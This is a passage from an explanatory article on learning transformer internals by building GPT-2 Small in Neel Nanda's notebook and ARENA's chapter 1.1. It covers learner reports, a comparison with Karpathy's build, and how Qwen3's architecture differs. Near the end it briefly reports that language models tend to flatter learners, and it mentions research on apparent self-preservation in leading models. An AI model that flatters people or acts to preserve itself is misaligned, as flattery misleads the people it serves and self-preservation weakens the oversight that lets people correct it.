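Another common mistake is forgetting to clear the gradients in the training loop. Gradients measure how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and PyTorch adds each step's gradients to those from earlier steps until the programmer clears them. If they aren't cleared, old gradients keep affecting each update, and the loss may jump around or stop falling. In *Transformer Lens*, a learner describes making this mistake in a similar tutorial. The loss fell steadily after the learner fixed it and a few other bugs.

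### Whether the notebook still runs

It is unclear whether the original notebook still runs on Colab without changes. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* mentions breaking changes made when the library was renamed from EasyTransformer. These shouldn't affect the original notebook, which installs an old EasyTransformer branch. Mandliya loaded GPT-2 from the same branch, but the post has no date, so it doesn't show how recently this worked. The setup also installs PySvelte, an unmaintained library for drawing charts. Mandliya's code never uses it, so it may not matter if PySvelte fails to install.

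The bigger risk is Transformers, the Hugging Face library that EasyTransformer gets GPT-2 from. Version 5 came out in January 2026, and the *Transformers v5 release notes* list significant changes to how it loads weights and tokenises text, both of which the notebook depends on. If Colab installs version 5 and the reference model fails to load, installing an older version may fix it.

A learner can also fill in the same classes with a newer version of Nanda's library. LP's rebuild, updated in January 2026, runs on TransformerLens 2.11.0. Its reference model is a `HookedTransformer`, which the learner loads with the same settings to prevent folding and centring. Loading it this way still works in version 3, but Larson (2026) says in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the maintainers intend to remove `HookedTransformer` in the next major version.

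Its replacement, `TransformerBridge`, leaves GPT-2's parameters unfolded by default, which suits the exercise. However, it wraps Hugging Face's GPT-2, which stores the query, key and value matrices as one large matrix. Few of its parameter names would probably match the notebook's, and with `strict=False` the loading code wouldn't report an error. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, the separate attention matrices are still available in their old shapes, so a learner could copy those by hand.

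## How courses use the tutorials and what learners report

In his guides, Nanda's advice on how much of GPT-2 a newcomer should write depends on what they want to do next. For the January 2023 hackathon, he treated the notebook as optional and suggested projects that need different amounts of background. He thinks participants can read the texts that most strongly activate a neuron and guess what it detects without really understanding transformers. Interpreting a tiny model that has learned an algorithmic task requires the basics of transformers, but not LayerNorm, tokenization or the unembedding. For projects on small language models with one to four layers, he says people definitely want the basics and would benefit from writing a transformer themselves.

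In a longer guide for people entering the field, he was stricter, saying that readers should write GPT-2 in the template notebook without copying and pasting. This step comes after training a small network to recognise handwritten digits and before learning to use his software library. When a reader asked how long the steps take, he guessed 10 to 20 hours for the transformer and 35 to 100 hours for all the fundamentals, but said he was extremely uncertain. He preferred to keep these figures out of the guide because people might feel bad if something they expected to take 20 hours took 60.

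Nanda's hackathon estimates for the two videos and the notebook total only 4.5 to 10.5 hours, perhaps because he didn't expect participants to finish.

By September 2025, Nanda was recommending chapter 1.1 of another course, ARENA, for the coding exercises, and his own videos as the starting point for anyone unsure what to do. He still marked coding a simple transformer as essential, but he allowed at most a month for all the basics, including the main research techniques and some reading. He thinks academics too often spend months on papers before they write any code.

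### ARENA's version of the build

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week training programme in London that publishes its exercises online. Its founder, Callum McDougall, credits Nanda's notebooks as the basis for several sections of the transformers chapter, but doesn't list them. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Build a transformer*, chapter 1.1 is one of these, and Nanda's videos build the same "clean implementation". Nanda's completed notebook is called the Clean Transformer Demo, which makes the connection fairly clear but doesn't show how much of his code remains in the chapter.

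The chapter has four parts: the model's inputs and outputs, the implementation, training and sampling. Nanda's video only touches on training. Sampling picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, usually with some adjustment, instead of always taking the most likely one. Temperature divides the logits by a chosen number before softmax. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With the earlier example of "the most important event in human", where the logits were 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

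| Next token | No adjustment | Temperature 2 | Top-k with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| history | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| life | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| soup | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0 |

A third method, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9, it keeps "history" and "life", which have a combined probability of 0.91. If p is 0.6, it keeps only "history". Unlike top-k, it keeps fewer tokens when a few tokens have most of the probability.

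McDougall has said that he turns research notebooks into exercises by first working through the notebook himself, then splitting it so that each exercise tests one idea and adding hints where he got stuck. He likes a section to end with a plot or model-generated text instead of just a passed test. He was describing later chapters, so he may have made chapter 1.1 differently.

The material is a lot of work for one day. arena-in-12-weeks makes training and sampling optional and warns that learners probably won't finish in one sitting. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a former participant and teaching assistant writes that the notebooks often deliberately contain more than anyone can do in a day, and that a day at ARENA has about six working hours.

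Other courses mostly seem to use Nanda's material through ARENA. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (2025) advertised a two-week course with ARENA content in which participants build GPT-2 Small, and one edition spent a single day on transformers. arena-in-12-weeks lists the videos themselves as further viewing and recommends ARENA's own lecture as the best preparation. *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025) recommends the videos to readers who want a deeper understanding of the architecture than its short introduction provides.

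### What learners gained and where they got stuck

Few learners have published accounts of working with Nanda's own version. One learner describes in *transformers explained again* how, after reading several posts and watching other videos, they filled many of the remaining gaps in their understanding by writing all the code along with Nanda, which "took a while". The notes still give the wrong width for GPT-2. Coding along couldn't have corrected this, because the tutorial builds the smallest GPT-2 model and doesn't use the width of the larger ones.

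Writing the code is a better way to correct mistakes about how the model works. For example, Stevens's belief that training sets the attention weights in advance would be hard to keep while writing the code that computes them from the input.

Two other learners appear to have used ARENA's version. In *Transformer Lens*, whose headings match those of chapter 1.1, one of them found the opening part on tokens useful, partly for checking that the software worked. The tutorial supplies a finished tokenizer, but this learner still wanted to be sure of understanding it. The other, LP, studied the chapter alone and then rebuilt the model with notes on the shape of every tensor, reasoning that someone who can follow the shapes understands the architecture. Following the shapes isn't enough, though, because an attention layer with no causal mask has the same shapes as a correct one.

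The only figures come from ARENA, which surveyed the 26 people who completed its programme in May and June 2026. Their average confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 out of 10 before the programme to 9.2 afterwards. Sixteen gave themselves a 10. One participant said the day spent building GPT-2 felt like learning "months of work in just a few hours". Others found the week on transformers and interpretability too fast, and some said they got through only about half of the material.

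On average, the participants thought they would have needed 2.4 weeks to learn that week's material on their own, compared with 3.2 and 3.5 weeks in earlier groups. ARENA doesn't say why the estimate fell. Better language models may have made studying alone easier, but the 2026 group was also ARENA's most academically senior so far.

This is weak evidence about the exercise itself. ARENA chose its participants from 571 applicants, so they were unusually able and motivated, and they had teachers and programming partners to help them. They rated their own confidence and took no test. Learners who write blog posts are also self-selected, because people who give up on a notebook rarely write about it.

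There doesn't seem to be any controlled study of either version. The closest is an unpublished comparison that James Hindmarch, who runs ARENA, mentions in the discussion of *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. ARENA looked at applicants close to the cut-off and found that attending affected what they did later. He concedes that having ARENA on their CV might explain this. Even if the teaching caused the effect, the comparison covers the whole programme, and the GPT-2 build takes up about a day of it.

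### Whether the exercises prepare people for research

The main criticism in the proposal is that ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, and come with tests and a single right answer. Researchers have to choose the question and design the experiment without a reference model. The proposal would make the existing notebooks an entry requirement and replace the taught weeks with four one-week research projects.

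Another past participant largely agreed. They valued the material on how transformers work much more than most of the course, but said solving the exercises had not made them much better at research. They got more from the people they met and from gaining the confidence to try research at all. They also knew excellent interpretability researchers who had never done anything like the notebooks.

Hindmarch expected research projects to work better than the current course for people who already knew the material, but he doubted whether enough people would reach that point, since many struggle to work through it on their own. This fits one 2026 participant's comment to ARENA that the programme's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

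The criticism also applies to Nanda's notebook, because it has the same kind of tests. But it is mainly an argument against spending weeks on such exercises, and a poor one against spending ten hours, especially since even this critic thought the transformer material was worth keeping.

Courses and learners can also make the exercise harder. NYU gave students on a 2026 course tests but almost no starter code, so they had to design the program themselves and write short functions to connect it to the tests. Thomas (2026) went further in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b*, building and training a language model from his own notes, without looking at his earlier code or the book on building language models he had started in December 2024. He also switched from PyTorch to JAX, another Python library, to make sure he was building it from scratch. This tests understanding much better than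 filling in blank classes, though he did it after a year and a half of study with many detours.

### Nanda's build and Karpathy's

Andrej Karpathy's video *Let's build GPT*, also from January 2023, is the obvious alternative. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trains a small model on a file of Shakespeare's plays. Each token is a single character, and the file has 65 distinct characters. He starts with a model that predicts each character from the previous one alone, then adds attention, MLP layers and the other parts in stages, and the loss falls as he does. The final model has about 10 million parameters and writes nonsense that looks like Shakespeare.

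Karpathy's approach is better for learning why a transformer has each of its parts, because the viewer sees how each addition changes the loss. It also teaches much more about training. In Nanda's build, the parts are fixed from the beginning and the aim is to reproduce an existing model exactly. The learner ends up with GPT-2 Small, whose heads and neurons researchers have studied for years. Someone who wants to look for induction heads or repeat the work on "John and Mary" can start straight away, whereas nobody has yet studied the heads and neurons of a newly trained Shakespeare model.

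For learners interested in interpretability who have time for only one video, Nanda's GPT-2 implementation is the better choice. Neither video is enough for people who want to train models. In *6/27*, a learner planning a period of study pairs ARENA with CS336, a Stanford course that also covers GPUs, scaling and data collection.

### Whether GPT-2 is too old

A learner might reasonably ask whether a model from 2019 still resembles the ones people use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their leading models, but many Chinese companies do. Qwen3, a family that Alibaba released in 2025, is a good comparison because Nanda recommended it that September as the default for interpretability research:

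| | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 12 | 36 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 4,096 |
| Position information | Learned vectors added at the start | Rotation of queries and keys |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Matrices in each MLP layer | 2 | 3 |
| Query heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Key and value heads per layer | 12 | 8 |

RMSNorm is a simpler LayerNorm. It divides by the root mean square of the vector, without subtracting the mean first, and has no learned shift:

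RMSNorm(x) = w × x / √(mean of x² + ε)

LayerNorm turned (1, 3) into (−1, 1) in the earlier example. RMSNorm with w = 1 divides it by √5 and gives (0.45, 1.34).

Rotary embeddings replace GPT-2's table of positions. Each head splits its queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. Suppose a query and a key both start as (1, 0) and the angle is 30 degrees per position. With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, they turn by 150 and 90 degrees and end up 60 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 it is 0.5 again, because the rotations affect the dot product only through the distance between the positions.

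arena-in-12-weeks tells learners that they can safely ignore rotary embeddings for its course. That is fine for building GPT-2, but a researcher who moves on to Qwen3 will need them. The combined query-key matrix that researchers analyse in GPT-2 becomes a different matrix for every distance. Qwen3 also normalises each query and key before comparing them, which complicates the analysis further.

The MLP layers gain a gate:

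MLP(x) = W_out (SiLU(W_gate x) × W_in x)

SiLU is a smooth function much like GELU, and the multiplication in the brackets is element by element. A neuron's activation therefore depends on two dot products with the input instead of one. The layer's output is still a sum over neurons, so researchers can divide it up in the same way.

Grouped-query attention reduces the memory needed to store the keys and values of earlier tokens during text generation. In Qwen3-8B, four query heads share each set of keys and values, so the software stores a quarter as many numbers as it would if each head had its own. Each query head still has its own attention weights. Alammar and Grootendorst teach grouped-query attention in *How Transformer LLMs Work* as one of the recent improvements to attention.

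The largest Qwen3 model also uses a mixture of experts. Each block has 128 small MLPs, called experts, and a learned router picks eight of them for each token, so only about 22 billion of the model's 235 billion parameters are active for any one token. A researcher has to examine which experts the router picked as well as what those experts output.

All of these models keep the residual stream, the causal mask, and the alternating attention and MLP layers. In Qwen3-8B, the final vector is a sum of 73 terms (the token embedding and the outputs of 72 layers) instead of 26. A good second exercise after finishing the notebook would be to adapt it to one of these models, which would mean changing the normalisation, attention and MLP classes and deleting the position embedding, but keeping the overall structure.

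Some newer models depart further from GPT-2. In Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025, three out of every four attention layers keep a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each token with all of them. The notebook's attention class is little help in understanding these layers. Even so, Stanford's *CS 224N Winter 2026 Assignment 3* (2026) describes the transformer as the prevailing architecture for frontier models and has students code one almost from scratch. Despite GPT-2's age, learners can reasonably start with it and study the differences afterwards.

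### Using language models to learn

Nanda's September 2025 guide recommends using language models throughout. He thinks they struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, and that learners should use them to fill gaps in their knowledge, such as the basics of PyTorch. He suggests giving a model the *Mathematical Framework* paper and asking it for exercises on transformer internals. The model can also write coding exercises in ARENA's style, with blank functions and tests.

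He also advises learners to explain a concept back to the model in their own words and ask for criticism. Because models tend to flatter, he recommends pretending that somebody else wrote the explanation. He suggests asking several models the same question and checking that they agree. ChatGPT's wrong answer to Stevens about predictions at earlier positions shows why checking matters, although models have improved a lot since then.

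Current models can easily fill in the whole notebook, so a learner who has one write the code could pass the tests without understanding anything. One NYU course found that AI autocomplete made it "much harder to engage deeply with the content" of its assignment. This was not an experiment, but it is consistent with Nanda's rule against copying and pasting. Colab has autocomplete built in, so a learner should turn it off before starting.

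The template notebook compares the learner's work with the real GPT-2, so the check doesn't depend on anyone's explanation being right. This also gives it an advantage over exercises written by a language model, which may put the same mistake into the exercise and the test.

### Nanda's change of research direction

The strongest reason to learn every operation was the hope of reverse engineering whole networks. By 2025 Nanda had become pessimistic about that goal and preferred what he calls a pragmatic approach. In the September guide, he suggests starting many investigations by talking to the model, reading its written reasoning and varying the prompt. He supervised a project on apparent self-preservation in leading models in which the researchers started this way and never needed more complicated methods.

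Nanda has changed the list of techniques he wants newcomers to learn accordingly. He now considers linear probes essential and direct logit attribution, which depends on the exact sum in the residual stream, only nice to have. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect something, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. To use one, a researcher needs to know what the residual stream is and where to read it, but doesn't need to know how to implement GELU.

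One of the guide's exercises illustrates how much a learner now needs to know. The learner collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones and runs GPT-2 Small on all of them. They average the residual stream in a middle layer for each group, then subtract the sad average from the happy one. Adding this vector to the stream as the model generates text should make the output happier, which the learner checks by asking another language model to rate it. The exercise makes sense to anyone who knows that layers pass information by adding vectors to a shared stream. The first video is probably enough preparation, although writing the model makes it easier to find the right tensor and notice when something has gone wrong.

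So Nanda's change of view weakens the case for mastering every detail more than it weakens the case for building a transformer once. He still calls building one essential, and ARENA has kept that exercise while changing much of what follows. ARENA (2026) listed "building your own GPT-2" for its autumn programme in the same week as the topic "Pragmatic Interpretability". It also recommends chapter 1.1 as preparation for all eight of its newer exercise sets, five of which are in a separate chapter on alignment science.
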